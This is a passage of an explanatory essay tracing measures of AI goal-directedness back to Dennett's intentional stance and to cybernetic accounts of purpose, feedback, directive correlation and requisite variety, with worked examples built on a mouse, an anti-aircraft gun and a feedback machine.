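# Where measures of goal-directedness come from: the intentional stance and cybernetics

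## Two ways of telling whether a system pursues a goal

Something is goal-directed if its behaviour tends towards some end. A person walking to a shop is goal-directed, and on many accounts so are a homing missile, a thermostat and a salmon returning to the stream where it hatched. Philosophers and biologists argued for much of the twentieth century about what makes something goal-directed. More recently, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have tried to measure goal-directedness, partly because many of the harms people fear from AI would come from systems that pursue goals.

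If a mouse in the middle of a small grid walks to a piece of cheese on its left or right, it may be pursuing the cheese, or it may have wandered there by chance. An observer could test this in two ways. One is to assume that the mouse wants cheese and check how well this predicts its moves. The other is to move the mouse somewhere else and check whether it still ends up at the cheese.

These two checks correspond to two families of scores. A behavioural-fit measure scores how well we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it pursues some goal. An outcome-robustness measure scores how reliably, or against what odds, a system reaches a target outcome, especially under disturbance. A mouse that tracks cheese well will do well on both, but the scores need different information, and a system can score high on one and low on the other.

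### Predicting the moves

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses the mouse example to introduce a behavioural-fit measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It defines a system as goal-directed to the extent that its behaviour is "well-predicted by the hypothesis" that it is optimising for a given goal. This definition is based on the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may credit a system with beliefs and desires when doing so helps us predict it. He called this way of predicting the intentional stance.

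Calculating a number from the definition requires a description of the behaviour and the goal. A policy describes the behaviour by giving the probability of each action in each situation. The mouse's policy might be to go towards the cheese with probability 0.8 and away from it with probability 0.2, whichever side the cheese is on. A utility function describes the goal by assigning higher numbers to the outcomes the system is assumed to favour, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The utility function is part of the observer's hypothesis, and the mouse need not have such numbers in its head.

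"The mouse wants cheese" still gives no definite prediction until the observer also assumes how competent the mouse is, since a perfect cheese-seeker would never turn away. MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of competence and keep the one that predicts best. For this mouse, the best predictor is a model that heads for the cheese four times in five.

The prediction's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse actually did. A prediction made with probability 1 that comes true scores 0, the best possible result. Lower probabilities score below zero, and an event given probability 0 scores minus infinity if it happens. A forecaster who gives the mouse no chance of turning away therefore scores minus infinity the first time it does, and later predictions can't make up for it. Logarithms are also convenient because the probability of a run of independent moves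 is the product of the probabilities of the single moves, so its logarithm is the sum of theirs.

With natural logarithms, the cheese hypothesis can expect to score

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50

on each move. A forecaster who ignores the cheese and gives each direction a probability of one half scores ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese. A mouse that never misses gets 0.69, which is the most that a single choice between two directions allows.

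Suppose the mouse makes ten such choices and goes towards the cheese in eight of them. Under the cheese hypothesis, that exact sequence has a probability of about 0.0067, compared with 0.00098 under coin-flipping. An observer who supposes that the mouse is after the cheese therefore gives the sequence about seven times the probability.

The result depends heavily on which situations the observer includes. If the cheese always lay to the right, a clockwork mouse that could only turn right would fit the cheese hypothesis perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues put the cheese on either side with equal probability, so the clockwork mouse succeeds half the time and scores zero. Their measure therefore already includes some of the variation that a person would introduce by interfering. But it covers only the variation in the model, and a mouse that can reach the cheese when the cheese is moved may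 still fail when someone moves the mouse.

### Disturbing the system

Outcome-robustness measures start from perturbations, which are changes imposed on a system while it is running. Alex Flint gives an example in the essay *The ground of optimization*. If you shift a sleeping dog by a few inches, it still finds its way to its water bowl when it wakes up. Most physical systems don't recover like this. If you shift one billiard ball by a few inches while the others are moving, they will probably all come to rest somewhere else. A satellite that gets a small push has no tendency to return to its old orbit.

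Flint describes the difference using dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how a system's state changes over time. An attractor is a state, or a small set of states, that a system moves towards and then stays near. Its basin of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system gets there. For a ball in a valley, the attractor is the lowest point and the basin is the valley. It makes little difference where inside the rim the ball starts or whether somebody knocks it on the way down, but a ball placed beyond the rim rolls somewhere else or stays put. Flint calls a system an "optimizing system" if it moves from a broad basin to a small set of target states despite perturbations.

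For the mouse, a state is an arrangement of mouse, cheese and grid, and the targets are the arrangements in which the mouse has the cheese. The clockwork mouse has a small basin, since it succeeds only from squares to the left of the cheese. A mouse that follows its nose may succeed from anywhere on the grid. But the basin also shrinks if someone builds a wall around the cheese, even if the mouse stays the same. Flint accepts this sort of consequence, and treats the thing that does the optimizing and the thing it works on as one system, without assuming that it contains a separate agent.

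With this approach, the observer needs no theory of what the mouse wants and no list of the actions open to it. However, the ball in the valley also qualifies, though Flint considers it a weak case because it recovers from changes of position and speed but not from, say, being reshaped into a cube. Many philosophers have wanted to exclude such cases altogether. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, regards a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl as a pseudo-case of goal-directedness, and argues that nobody has found a definition in terms of observable behaviour that excludes the marble and also allows for goals that a system fails to reach. By contrast, a behavioural-fit measure cannot give the marble a score until someone has decided what counts as its choices, and the marble does not obviously have any.

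### The problem of future causes

Scientists had a reason to be wary of explaining behavior by goals long before anyone tried to measure them. "The mouse turned left in order to get the cheese" explains the turn by a meal that comes later. If the explanation is causal, the cause comes after its effect. The explanation also seems just as good if a cat arrives first and the mouse never eats, even though a meal that never happens cannot have caused the turn.

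Teleology is the explanation of things by their ends. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow wrote that it had been discredited chiefly because people defined it to imply "a cause subsequent in time to a given effect". They thought that scientists, in rejecting the future cause, had needlessly rejected purpose as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised February 2026) still lists backwards causation among the objections to talk of purpose in biology, along with the charges that such talk posits a special life-force and attributes minds to things that have none.

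The philosopher Matthew Tugby thinks the objection rests on a misunderstanding (*Teleology*, 2024). A knife can have the function of cutting even if it never cuts anything, in which case there is no future cutting to act on it. A statement about its function must therefore be at least partly about what the knife can do now. That seems right, but it leaves open what present fact about the mouse makes its turn a turn towards cheese.

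An obvious candidate for the cause of goal-directed behavior is the agent's intention to bring the goal about, which, as Okasha explains, exists before the action and can cause it in the ordinary way. But intentions don't explain every case, since a tadpole turning into a frog has none. The biologist Ernst Mayr instead proposed an evolved program, present in the organism before the process begins. Okasha calls the idea of a genetic program "at best a metaphor", because genes respond so much to their surroundings, and prefers to look for an inner state that represents the goal.

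Rosenblueth and colleagues instead made no claim about causes. Purposefulness, as they defined it, was "quite independent of causality, initial or final", and an observer could recognise it in the relation between a system's behaviour and its surroundings. Both families of measures can avoid treating the goal as a future cause in a similar way. In a behavioural-fit measure, the goal is part of a hypothesis that the observer holds now and that is justified by how well it predicts. In an outcome-robustness measure, the goal is a region in the space of possible states, and ordinary forces acting at each moment carry the system there, as they carry a ball to the floor of a valley.

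A further problem is that a system may never reach its goal. Tugby discusses the philosopher Israel Scheffler's example of a dog shut in a cave and pawing at the door. If the door stays shut, the dog's behaviour produces no outcome that would show an observer its goal. In Tugby's own example, a baby cries in the night while both parents sleep through it, and it might have wanted milk, play or a cuddle. Identifying the dog's goal by what it would have done if the door had opened doesn't solve the problem. If there were a hard frost outside, the dog might feel the cold on its nose and stay in, although it had been trying to get out until then. Adding "provided that its goal did not change" would exclude this case, but it relies on the notion of a goal, which the test was supposed to explain.

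This problem is worse for outcome-robustness measures, which have no successes to count unless the door opens in some of the tests. A behavioural-fit measure can handle ordinary failure, because a mouse that heads for the cheese but loses it to a cat has still made the predicted moves. But it cannot handle a case that Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) describe in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, where they remove the cheese from the grid. All policies then serve the goal equally well, so the measure cannot distinguish a mouse searching for cheese from one walking about at random. MacDermott and colleagues prove that their score is zero whenever a system cannot affect the outcome in question, so both mice score zero. Okasha gives an example of an unreachable goal from nature, a salmon whose home stream has dried up.

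Rajcic and Søgaard go further and conclude that these scores describe how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of the system. The empty grid alone does not establish this conclusion, because an instrument can miss something that is there. Their argument from granularity supports it better. The mouse may be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and in a grid with a single piece of cheese all three hypotheses predict the same moves. An experimenter can separate them by replacing the cheese with another food, but one can always describe the goal more finely than the last experiment tested.

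### Influence and resemblance

An account of purpose from the 1940s and a score from the 2020s can be very similar without one having come from the other. A later author may cite earlier work, as MacDermott and colleagues cite Dennett, or learn an idea indirectly, for example from an engineering textbook on feedback. Two people may also reach similar ideas independently, since anyone who has watched a dog find its bowl could conclude that goals persist despite disturbances.

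The historian Quentin Skinner (1966), in *The Limits of Historical Explanations*, examined what it takes to show that one thinker influenced another. The connection has to be close enough to be "separable from chance", and resemblance alone does not show that. He was almost as suspicious of an author's own acknowledgement. People who name a famous predecessor may have picked up the idea second-hand, may want the prestige of the name, or may be hiding a less interesting source. He concluded that no procedure can turn such testimony into evidence of the relationship itself.

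This seems too strict for technical papers. If an author reuses a definition or an equation, readers can find evidence of it by comparing the paper with the original, whatever the acknowledgement says. Skinner's caution does apply to citations in an introduction, which may record where an idea came from or may have been added after the mathematics was finished. Historians can rarely show that the later author could not have found the idea elsewhere or thought of it alone.

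We therefore have to check each supposed link between the older accounts of purpose and the modern measures separately. We first check whether the modern author cites the older work and how they use it, then whether a chain of intermediate authors connects the two. If we find neither a citation nor a chain, we can claim only that the ideas are similar.

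## 1943 to 1959: Purpose as control by negative feedback

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* grew out of wartime work on anti-aircraft guns. Wiener recalled in *Cybernetics* (1948) that by the start of the Second World War, aeroplanes flew at a sizeable fraction of the speed of a shell. A gunner therefore had to aim where the plane would be when the shell arrived. Wiener and Bigelow tried to build a device that would forecast this position from the plane's past course.

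The simplest forecast assumes the plane will keep flying straight, but a pilot under fire will probably dodge. His choices are limited, because too sharp a turn would knock him out or break up the plane, and under stress he will probably do what he was trained to do. Wiener and Bigelow therefore had to describe the pilot's behaviour mathematically, and often a human gunner's too, to build a machine that accounted for it. Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the project did not succeed, but that it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as the work of systems that reduce the difference between the current state and an intended one.

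Engineers already used the term "negative feedback" for a system's use of the gap between its present state and a goal state to reduce that gap. Wiener's example is a ship's steering engine. The helmsman's wheel sets an angle, and the difference between that angle and the tiller's actual angle opens steam valves, which turn the tiller until the difference disappears. If friction slows the tiller, the difference persists, so more steam comes in and the engine pushes harder. But if the correction is too abrupt, the tiller overshoots, and each new correction overshoots further in the opposite direction until the mechanism breaks down.

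Wiener and Bigelow suspected that people pick up pencils in a similar way. We decide to pick up the pencil, not to contract certain muscles, and the nervous system keeps receiving feedback about how far the hand still has to go. If this is right, the action should fail when the feedback is missing. This happens in tabes dorsalis, a form of syphilis that damages the sense of where one's limbs are, unless sight or another sense makes up for the loss. The action should also fail when the feedback is excessive, so they asked Rosenblueth whether any disease made patients overshoot and then oscillate uncontrollably. He answered at once that purpose tremor did, and that it often went with injury to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain.

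Wiener called this "a most significant confirmation" of their hypothesis. They had worked out what the symptom should look like before they asked about it, so it is better evidence than a known symptom explained afterward. But it was a single resemblance, and the three men only suggested that the cerebellum mainly controls feedback.

In *Organisms as Agents*, Nahas (2025) connects the 1943 paper with another possible influence, an American school of psychologists and philosophers who wanted to study purpose through outward behaviour. Wiener knew several of them from graduate school at Harvard, including Ralph Barton Perry, who had already compared purposive behaviour to machines such as thermostats. Wiener could have met the idea there, but this doesn't show that he took it from them.

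### Classifying behaviour

Rosenblueth and colleagues wanted a way to describe behaviour that would work equally well for animals and machines. Their "behavioristic" method therefore considers only an object's inputs, which are outside events that change it, and its outputs, which are changes it produces in its surroundings. They defined behaviour as any change in the object relative to those surroundings. They left questions about what an object is made of and how its parts fit together to what they called functional study. An observer could describe a torpedo chasing a ship and a shark chasing a seal in much the same terms, even though the two are built very differently.

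They first divided behaviour by the source of its energy. In active behaviour, the object itself supplies the energy. A thrown stone and a bird soaring on the wind are both passive. Their scheme considers purpose only in active behaviour, so a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley does not count as purposeful.

Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and otherwise it is purposeless, or random. A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with some other object or event. A roulette wheel is purposeless by design. A clock is also purposeless because its movement leads to no final condition, although somebody made it for a purpose and it moves in an orderly way. A gun isn't purposeful either, because a person can equally well fire it at random. Rosenblueth and colleagues described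 machines such as a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism as "intrinsically purposeful".

Rosenblueth and colleagues then divided purposeful behaviour by whether signals from the goal guide it along the way. They reserved the word "teleological" for behaviour guided like this, which is purpose controlled by negative feedback. The torpedo's behaviour is teleological. A snake's strike at a frog is purposeful but not teleological, because it is probably over before nerve impulses could travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles to correct the snake's aim.

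This division conflicts with the paper's statement that all purposeful behaviour "may be considered to require negative feed-back". Nahas suggests that the paper uses the term in two ways, both for a signal from the frog that sets off the snake's strike and for signals from the ship that steer the torpedo throughout. That explains the snake, but it stretches the definition of negative feedback, in which the remaining error controls the behaviour. It doesn't explain another of the paper's examples, a machine that someone has set to run into a light although it cannot detect light. This machine never receives a signal from its goal, and it is hard to see why it should count as purposeful when an aimed gun does not.

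The last division concerns prediction. An amoeba follows the source that attracts it, with no sign that it anticipates where a moving source will go. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is about to be. Rosenblueth and colleagues called this first-order prediction, because the cat has to predict only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target needs second-order prediction, because the thrower has to predict the paths of both the target and the stone. Shooting with a bow or a sling requires a higher order. By this count, the anti-aircraft gunner's problem is at least second-order.

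Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow argued that an animal's senses limit what it can predict. A bloodhound on a trail makes no predictions, in their view, because it can judge only distance from the smell. They thought the nervous system also sets a limit, and guessed that rats and dogs cannot manage third- or fourth-order prediction while humans may be capable of quite high orders. They gave no experimental evidence for this. They also admitted that their divisions were somewhat arbitrary and that behaviour could be classified in many other ways, for example by whether output is proportional to input.

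### A feedback loop in numbers

A small calculation shows why feedback can either reach a goal or miss it ever more widely. Suppose that a machine runs along a track with a lamp at the 100 mark, and starts at 90. At each step it measures its distance from the lamp and moves by some multiple *k* of that distance:

new position = old position + *k* × (100 − old position)

With *k* = 0.5, the machine covers half the remaining distance with each move. With *k* = 2.5, it responds to a gap of 10 by moving 25.

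| *k* | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 | 95 | 97.5 | 98.75 | 99.38 |
| 1.5 | 90 | 105 | 97.5 | 101.25 | 99.38 |
| 2 | 90 | 110 | 90 | 110 | 90 |
| 2.5 | 90 | 115 | 77.5 | 133.75 | 49.38 |

Each step multiplies the error, the distance still to go, by 1 − *k*. The error therefore shrinks only if *k* is between 0 and 2. Between 1 and 2 the machine overshoots, but by less each time. At 2 it swings back and forth for ever, and above 2 the swings grow. If *k* is negative, the machine moves away from the lamp, and speeds up as it gets further away. This is positive feedback, which adds to an error instead of correcting it.

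Delay makes overshooting much more likely. Suppose the machine acts on the distance it measured one step earlier. With *k* = 1.5, which worked in the table, its positions are now 90, 90, 105, 120, 112.5, 82.5 and 63.75, and the swings keep growing. At 105 it has already passed the lamp, but it still acts on the measurement taken at 90, so it moves further away. With this delay, the machine settles only if *k* is below 1.

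Rosenblueth and colleagues described the same failure without the arithmetic. If nothing damps the swings of a light-following machine, they wrote, feedback meant to be negative becomes positive at certain frequencies of oscillation. They compared this to a patient with cerebellar disease who tries to drink a glass of water. The patient shows no obvious disturbance at rest, but the hand swings more and more widely as the glass approaches the mouth, and the water spills.

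### Interpretation or physiological fact

The definition of purposeful behaviour rests on the words "may be interpreted". Rosenblueth and colleagues expected readers to find these words vague, and conceded that the definition was "operationally largely meaningless", meaning that it did not tell an observer what to measure. They defended the concept of purpose by appealing to voluntary acts, whose purpose, they wrote, is "not a matter of arbitrary interpretation but a physiological fact". When we lift a glass of water, for example, we choose to bring it to the mouth, and the muscles follow automatically.

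These two standards differ because two observers may reasonably interpret the same movement differently, whereas a physiological fact doesn't depend on an observer. It is also a fact about the inside of the body, which their method deliberately ignores. They pointed out that an experimenter who stimulates the motor area of the brain produces a movement without a purpose. An observer who saw only the arm go up might not be able to tell that movement from a purposeful one.

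An observer using the behaviouristic method could partly close this gap by intervening. Someone raising a glass to drink will usually correct for a nudge to the elbow, whereas an arm moved by an electrode may not. But the observer still has to assume a goal for the movement in order to decide what counts as a correction.

Negative feedback made the account more precise without solving this problem. Rosenblueth and colleagues defined the error in teleological behaviour as the difference between the object's present state and "the final state interpreted as the purpose". An observer therefore has to choose that final state before saying that the error controls the behaviour. This is easy for a steering engine, since the wheel shows the angle that the helmsman wants, but for an animal the observer has to guess which state is the purpose.

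On Nahas's reading, which makes the paper more consistent, causes belong to the functional study of how an object works, while purpose belongs to the behaviouristic study of how it relates to its surroundings. That would explain why Rosenblueth and colleagues thought purpose had nothing to do with causality. But it makes the appeal to physiology harder to understand, because physiology is functional study.

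### Taylor's criticism and the reply

In October 1950, *Philosophy of Science* published *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, in which Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, attacked the 1943 paper's definitions one at a time. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same issue with *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, complaining that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything they had written.

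Some of Taylor's objections do little to weaken the 1943 paper's account. He noted, for example, that if behaviour is any change relative to the surroundings, a perfectly still object with other things moving around it is behaving. This is true, but the paper had already called the term too broad to be useful without further distinctions. The first of these distinctions excludes the still object because it supplies no energy for anything.

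The word "correlation" causes more trouble. Taylor observed that the 1943 paper uses it only once and doesn't define it, and he took it to mean only that two things stand in some mutual relation. But almost anything ends up in some relation to something else. When a clock's hands reach twelve as a church bell rings for noon, they stand in a definite relation in time to another event, so the clock is purposeful after all if such a relation is enough for a goal.

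Rosenblueth and Wiener had a good answer to this objection, whether or not they intended it as one. As Tugby reports, they held that an observer can test for a goal by putting the system in different situations and checking whether it changes its behaviour to reach the same end. A torpedo passes this test because it turns when the ship turns, but the clock fails because its hands move no faster if the bell rings at half past eleven. The test lets observers experiment as well as interpret, although they still have to think of a goal before they can test for it. The philosopher of biology Gerd Sommerhoff built a similar idea into his definition of directive correlation in the same year.

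Taylor also doubted that anyone could pick out the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes. A torpedo's goal might be to sink ships only because the people who built it want to sink ships. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied that a machine's goal can differ from its designer's. In an example that Tugby (2024) discusses in *The property of goal-directedness*, somebody designs a weapon that turns out to be organised so as to kill innocent people. Rosenblueth and Wiener also asked readers to imagine a car following a man along a road to run him down, and asked what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour if sense organs and controls steered it instead of a human driver. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of feedback devices, uses the car passage as an epigraph.

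It may make very little difference to predicting the car, and the man on the road has the same reason to jump aside. The weapon likewise shows that an observer can discover what a machine pursues without consulting its designer. Neither example proves that the machine has a purpose of its own. One could say that the weapon is malfunctioning, but that would mean judging it by the designer's purpose. Nahas sides with later critics of cybernetics, such as the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that a goal has to belong to some agent and that a machine's purposes are those of the people who make and use it. The reply shows that we can study the pursuit of a target without settling whose purpose it is, though it doesn't refute the critics' view.

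Taylor's pendulum is harder to deal with. After a gust of wind, a pendulum swings back and forth less and less until it hangs straight down again. Taylor had restated negative feedback as the effects of an object's behaviour acting back on it "to oppose whatever it is doing". A pendulum nearly fits that wording, because the further out it swings, the more strongly gravity pulls it back.

The 1943 classification could exclude the pendulum as passive, because it gets its energy from the wind. But Rosenblueth and Wiener gave up this exclusion in their reply. Nahas notes that they revised their scheme to allow passive objects to be purposeful, and gave a compass needle and a weighted roulette wheel as examples. If the needle has a purpose, it is hard to deny that a pendulum does too, since it swings back to the vertical as the needle swings to north.

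Rosenblueth and Wiener could still deny that the pendulum is teleological. Tugby argues that pendulums are clearly not negative feedback mechanisms, since such mechanisms have something like a sensor that detects the current state of affairs. But this defence requires an observer to look for a sensor inside the object, which the behaviouristic method was supposed to make unnecessary. Rosenblueth and Wiener also held that goal-directedness comes in degrees, so they could have accepted the pendulum as a very weak case, and Tugby suspects they would have been happy to. That position is consistent, but it gives up a sharp distinction between purposeful things and things that merely settle into equilibrium.

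Taylor argued in a rejoinder that purpose requires a desire for something and a belief about how to get it. This excludes the pendulum, but it also excludes the torpedo. He also raised the problem of goals that do not exist, which the reply had not dealt with.

### Absent goals and multiple goals

Scientists may spend years looking for a chemical element that doesn't exist. Their search is surely goal-directed, but it is hard to say what its goal is under the 1943 definition, which describes a goal as a final condition in which the searcher reaches a correlation with another object or event. Because the element doesn't exist, the searcher can't reach a correlation with it, and it can't send the signals that negative feedback needs. Tugby traces this objection to Taylor's rejoinder and notes that Israel Scheffler, whose example of the trapped dog appeared earlier, took it up in 1959 and again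 in a 1963 book.

The machine with *k* = 2.5 also fails, but its failure is not a problem for the feedback account, because the lamp is there and the machine responds to it. An observer who couldn't see the lamp could work out where it was by assuming that *k* and the target stay the same. If the machine moves from 90 to 115 and then to 77.5, the only target that fits is 100. A torpedo that chases a decoy is harder to account for. The signals that guide it come from the decoy, so a strict feedback account would make the decoy its goal, although most people would say that the torpedo is after the ship. If somebody fires the torpedo into an empty sea, there are no signals at all.

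Thermostats largely escape this objection. If the heater is broken, the room may never reach 20 degrees, but the thermostat can still compare the actual temperature with its setting. Some later defenders of the cybernetic account extended this point to feedback systems in general. As Tugby explains, the philosopher Frederick Adams argued in 1979 that a feedback system works from an inner representation of its target, such as the position of a thermostat's dial, rather than from signals sent by the target. The goal can then exist as a setting even if nothing in the world matches it. Critics replied that a thermostat doesn't literally represent anything, because it has nothing like a mind. Adams's proposal also abandons the 1943 method, since the observer has to find out what is inside the system.

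Scheffler called his other objection the difficulty of multiple goals. Suppose a cat is crouching in front of a mousehole and no mouse comes out. We would say it is waiting for a mouse, but as long as nothing happens, its behaviour is also compatible with other goals, such as catching a bird. Tugby considers the same kind of reply he tries for the trapped dog, that the cat would have chased a mouse if one had appeared, so a mouse could be its goal even if none ever comes.

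Scheffler pointed out that the cat would have gone for a bowl of cream as well as a mouse, had one been within range, yet we don't think it was crouching there to get cream. This is a serious problem for the test that Rosenblueth and Wiener recommended. An experimenter who puts out a mouse and then a bowl of cream learns that the cat likes both, but not which one it was waiting for.

The repair can also fail in the other direction, as when frost would keep the trapped dog in its cave. One could answer by asking what the animal would do if its psychological state stayed the same, but something outside the cat might still get in the way, such as a door that closes in front of it. Tugby objects that if we rule out all such obstacles, we have to say what an obstacle is. A full list would never end, and if an obstacle is anything that stops the cat from getting the mouse, we have said only that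 the cat would get the mouse unless something stopped it.

Even regular behaviour in real trials may suggest the wrong goal. Tugby borrows the philosopher Douglas Ehring's example of a bird of prey that keeps missing slightly, so that it usually wounds its victims without killing them. An observer who took the usual outcome to be the goal would conclude that the bird was trying to wound.

The 1950 reply therefore resolves neither difficulty, though experiments can reduce the second. An experimenter can test whether the cat leaves when the smell of mice is gone, or whether it crouches at holes where it has never seen a mouse. Where the cat has chosen to sit is also evidence. A cat that wanted cream would have little reason to crouch at a mousehole, so the mouse hypothesis predicts its behaviour better than the cream hypothesis does, even though the cat would accept either food. An observer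 using this evidence has to compare how well different goals predict what the cat is already doing, and neither the feedback account nor the test of changed circumstances includes such a comparison.

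## 1950 to 1977: Goals as outcomes held constant under variation

A good anti-aircraft gunner aims where the aircraft will be, and would have aimed somewhere else if the aircraft had been on a different course. In *Analytical Biology* (1950), Gerd Sommerhoff defined goal-directed behaviour in terms of this kind of match between what a system does and the circumstances it faces. He called the match directive correlation, and it does not require feedback.

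### Sommerhoff's definition

The definition has four terms. The focal condition is the outcome, here a hit. The response is what the system does to bring it about, here the direction the gun points. The environmental circumstances are whatever the response has to suit, here the aircraft's course when the gun fires. The coenetic variable is an earlier condition that affects both the response and the circumstances. Here it is the aircraft's position when the gunner first sights it, which influences both where the gunner aims and where the aircraft is a few seconds later.

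Sommerhoff's definition requires that the coenetic variable could have taken other values. Changing it within some range would have to change both the response and the circumstances, and each new response would have to match the new circumstances, meaning that together they lead to the focal condition. Pairs that do not match must fail to produce it.

A single hit therefore doesn't establish directive correlation, because the definition is about what would have happened if the aircraft had come from elsewhere.

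Each part of the definition excludes something. A gun that always points the same way may hit an aircraft that happens to fly into its line of fire, but its response does not vary. A gunner who swings the gun at random may hit the aircraft, but then the aim and the aircraft's course have no common cause. If the shell were so powerful that it destroyed any aircraft in the sky wherever the gunner aimed, the gunner might still follow the aircraft carefully, but the aiming would make no difference to the outcome. The requirement that mismatched pairs fail excludes this last case.

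Read strictly, that requirement is also a problem for more ordinary shells. If a shell bursts widely enough to bring down an aircraft slightly to one side, some imperfect aims will succeed too. We could deal with this by counting any aim that is close enough as a match, as long as some aims would still miss.

### Five aircraft positions and five aims

Suppose the aircraft can be in any of five positions, numbered from left to right, and the gun has one aim for each. The table below shows how many positions the aircraft is to the right of the shot. A negative number means it is to the left, and 0 means a hit.

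| Aircraft's position | Aim 1 | Aim 2 | Aim 3 | Aim 4 | Aim 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A gun that tracks the aircraft always uses the aim with the same number as the aircraft's position, so it hits in all five cases, while a gun stuck on aim 3 hits in only one. An observer who saw aircraft only in position 3 would see both guns hit every time.

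The degree of directive correlation depends on how much variation in the coenetic variable the response can match. If the tracking gun's mount jams so that the gun can turn only between aims 2 and 4, it will hit aircraft in three positions instead of five. It still shows directive correlation, but over a narrower range. The fixed gun shows none, because its aim never changes.

Systems that cope with different kinds of variation are harder to compare. One gun might hit aircraft in all five positions but only in still air, while another hits them in only three positions but in any wind. Sommerhoff's definition lets us describe what each gun can do, but to say which is more goal-directed, we would have to decide how much weight to give changes in wind relative to changes in position. The number of positions also depends on how finely we divide the sky. Any single score for robustness involves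 choices like these.

### Regulation without an error signal

Sommerhoff's account easily handles a snake that strikes at a frog too quickly to correct its aim, which was an awkward case for the 1943 paper because it relied on negative feedback. The frog's position just before the strike affects both where the snake aims and where the frog is when the snake arrives. If the snake would have struck at a different spot had the frog been sitting there, its strike can show directive correlation without any correction on the way.

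*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) uses Sommerhoff's scheme to define regulation in general, then proves a theorem about regulators and models. Its example is a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The set of disturbances, which the paper identifies with Sommerhoff's coenetic variable, includes the bird's angle of approach, the hunter's posture, the wind and the direction of the light. The regulator consists of the relevant variables in the hunter's brain, and the rest of the system consists of the other variables that affect the bird and the gun. Regulation succeeds if, for every disturbance in the set, the regulator and the rest of the system together produce a hit.

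Feedback is one way of achieving this. Conant and Ashby called regulation "error-controlled" if information about a disturbance reaches the regulator only through the disturbance's effect on the system. In "cause-controlled" regulation, the regulator detects the disturbance directly. A cow's brain uses both methods to regulate the temperature of its blood. If the blood cools, a centre in the brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. But if ice-cold air blows past the cow, the temperature in its brain rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin detect the cold and the body begins to respond.

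Conant and Ashby considered error control "primitive and demonstrably inferior". An error-controlled system can respond only after some error has occurred, so it cannot hold the outcome perfectly constant. A cause-controlled system can in principle, but in practice this depends on detecting the cause in time and knowing its effect. If a cow has a fever, for example, its skin may give no useful warning. Feedback can correct an error whatever caused it, and Conant and Ashby described the cow's error-controlled reflex as a reserve.

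Their version of regulation is also broader than Sommerhoff's, because it requires only that the outcome be good for every disturbance, whether or not the response makes any difference. A gun with the enormous shell would meet this requirement even if it never moved.

### Requisite variety

The same table can show how many responses a system needs to hold an outcome constant. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby proved a general result about this, which he called the law of requisite variety, in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Variety here means the number of different possibilities. In Ashby's game, the disturbance determines the row, the regulator's response determines the column, and the table gives the outcome.

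Ashby assumed that the regulator makes exactly one response to each disturbance, and that the same response never produces the same outcome for two different disturbances. Under these assumptions, if there are *r* disturbances and *c* possible responses, there must be at least *r*/*c* different outcomes.

To prove the law, suppose the regulator is to produce the same outcome in every row. Each column contains that outcome at most once, so the regulator has to use a new column for each row. When it has used every column, the next row must produce a different outcome. One outcome can therefore cover at most *c* rows, and covering all *r* rows takes at least *r*/*c* outcomes. The law sets only a minimum, which a regulator may not be able to reach because the outcomes may not be arranged in the table in a way that allows it.

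The gun table satisfies both assumptions. With one aim, five aircraft positions always produce five different outcomes. With two aims, there must be at least 5/2 outcomes, so at least three. A gunner limited to aims 2 and 4 can reach this minimum by using aim 2 for positions 1 and 2, and aim 4 for positions 3, 4 and 5. The outcomes are then −1, 0, −1, 0 and 1. The gunner needs all five aims to reduce the outcomes to one.

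Ashby also stated the law in logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction:

variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses

Measured in bits (logarithms to base 2), five positions have a variety of about 2.32 and two aims have a variety of 1, so the outcome has a variety of at least 1.32, equivalent to 2.5 possibilities. Ashby summed up the result informally as "only variety can destroy variety", meaning that a regulator can suppress the effects of many different disturbances only if it has enough different responses.

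The law depends on the assumption about columns. If we replace the numbers in the gun table with "hit" and "miss", each column contains four misses, and a gunner who wants to miss every time needs only two aims. Aim 1 misses every aircraft except one in position 1, and aim 2 misses that one. The outcome is always a miss, although 5/2 would suggest at least three different outcomes. Ashby extended the law to such tables by subtracting a further term, log *k*, when each outcome appears *k* times in a column. This term represents variety that the surroundings absorb without help from the regulator.

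Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, called the law a "limited tautology" and argued that designers who treat it as an empirical truth may miss other ways of controlling a system. Ashby had already said that the law owed nothing to experiment, since it is about which arrangements of a table are possible, and this is not a flaw in a mathematical theorem. But whether the theorem applies to a particular gun or animal is an empirical question, because the table has to describe that gun or animal correctly. For example, if a wide shell makes several aims equivalent, the gunner needs fewer of them.

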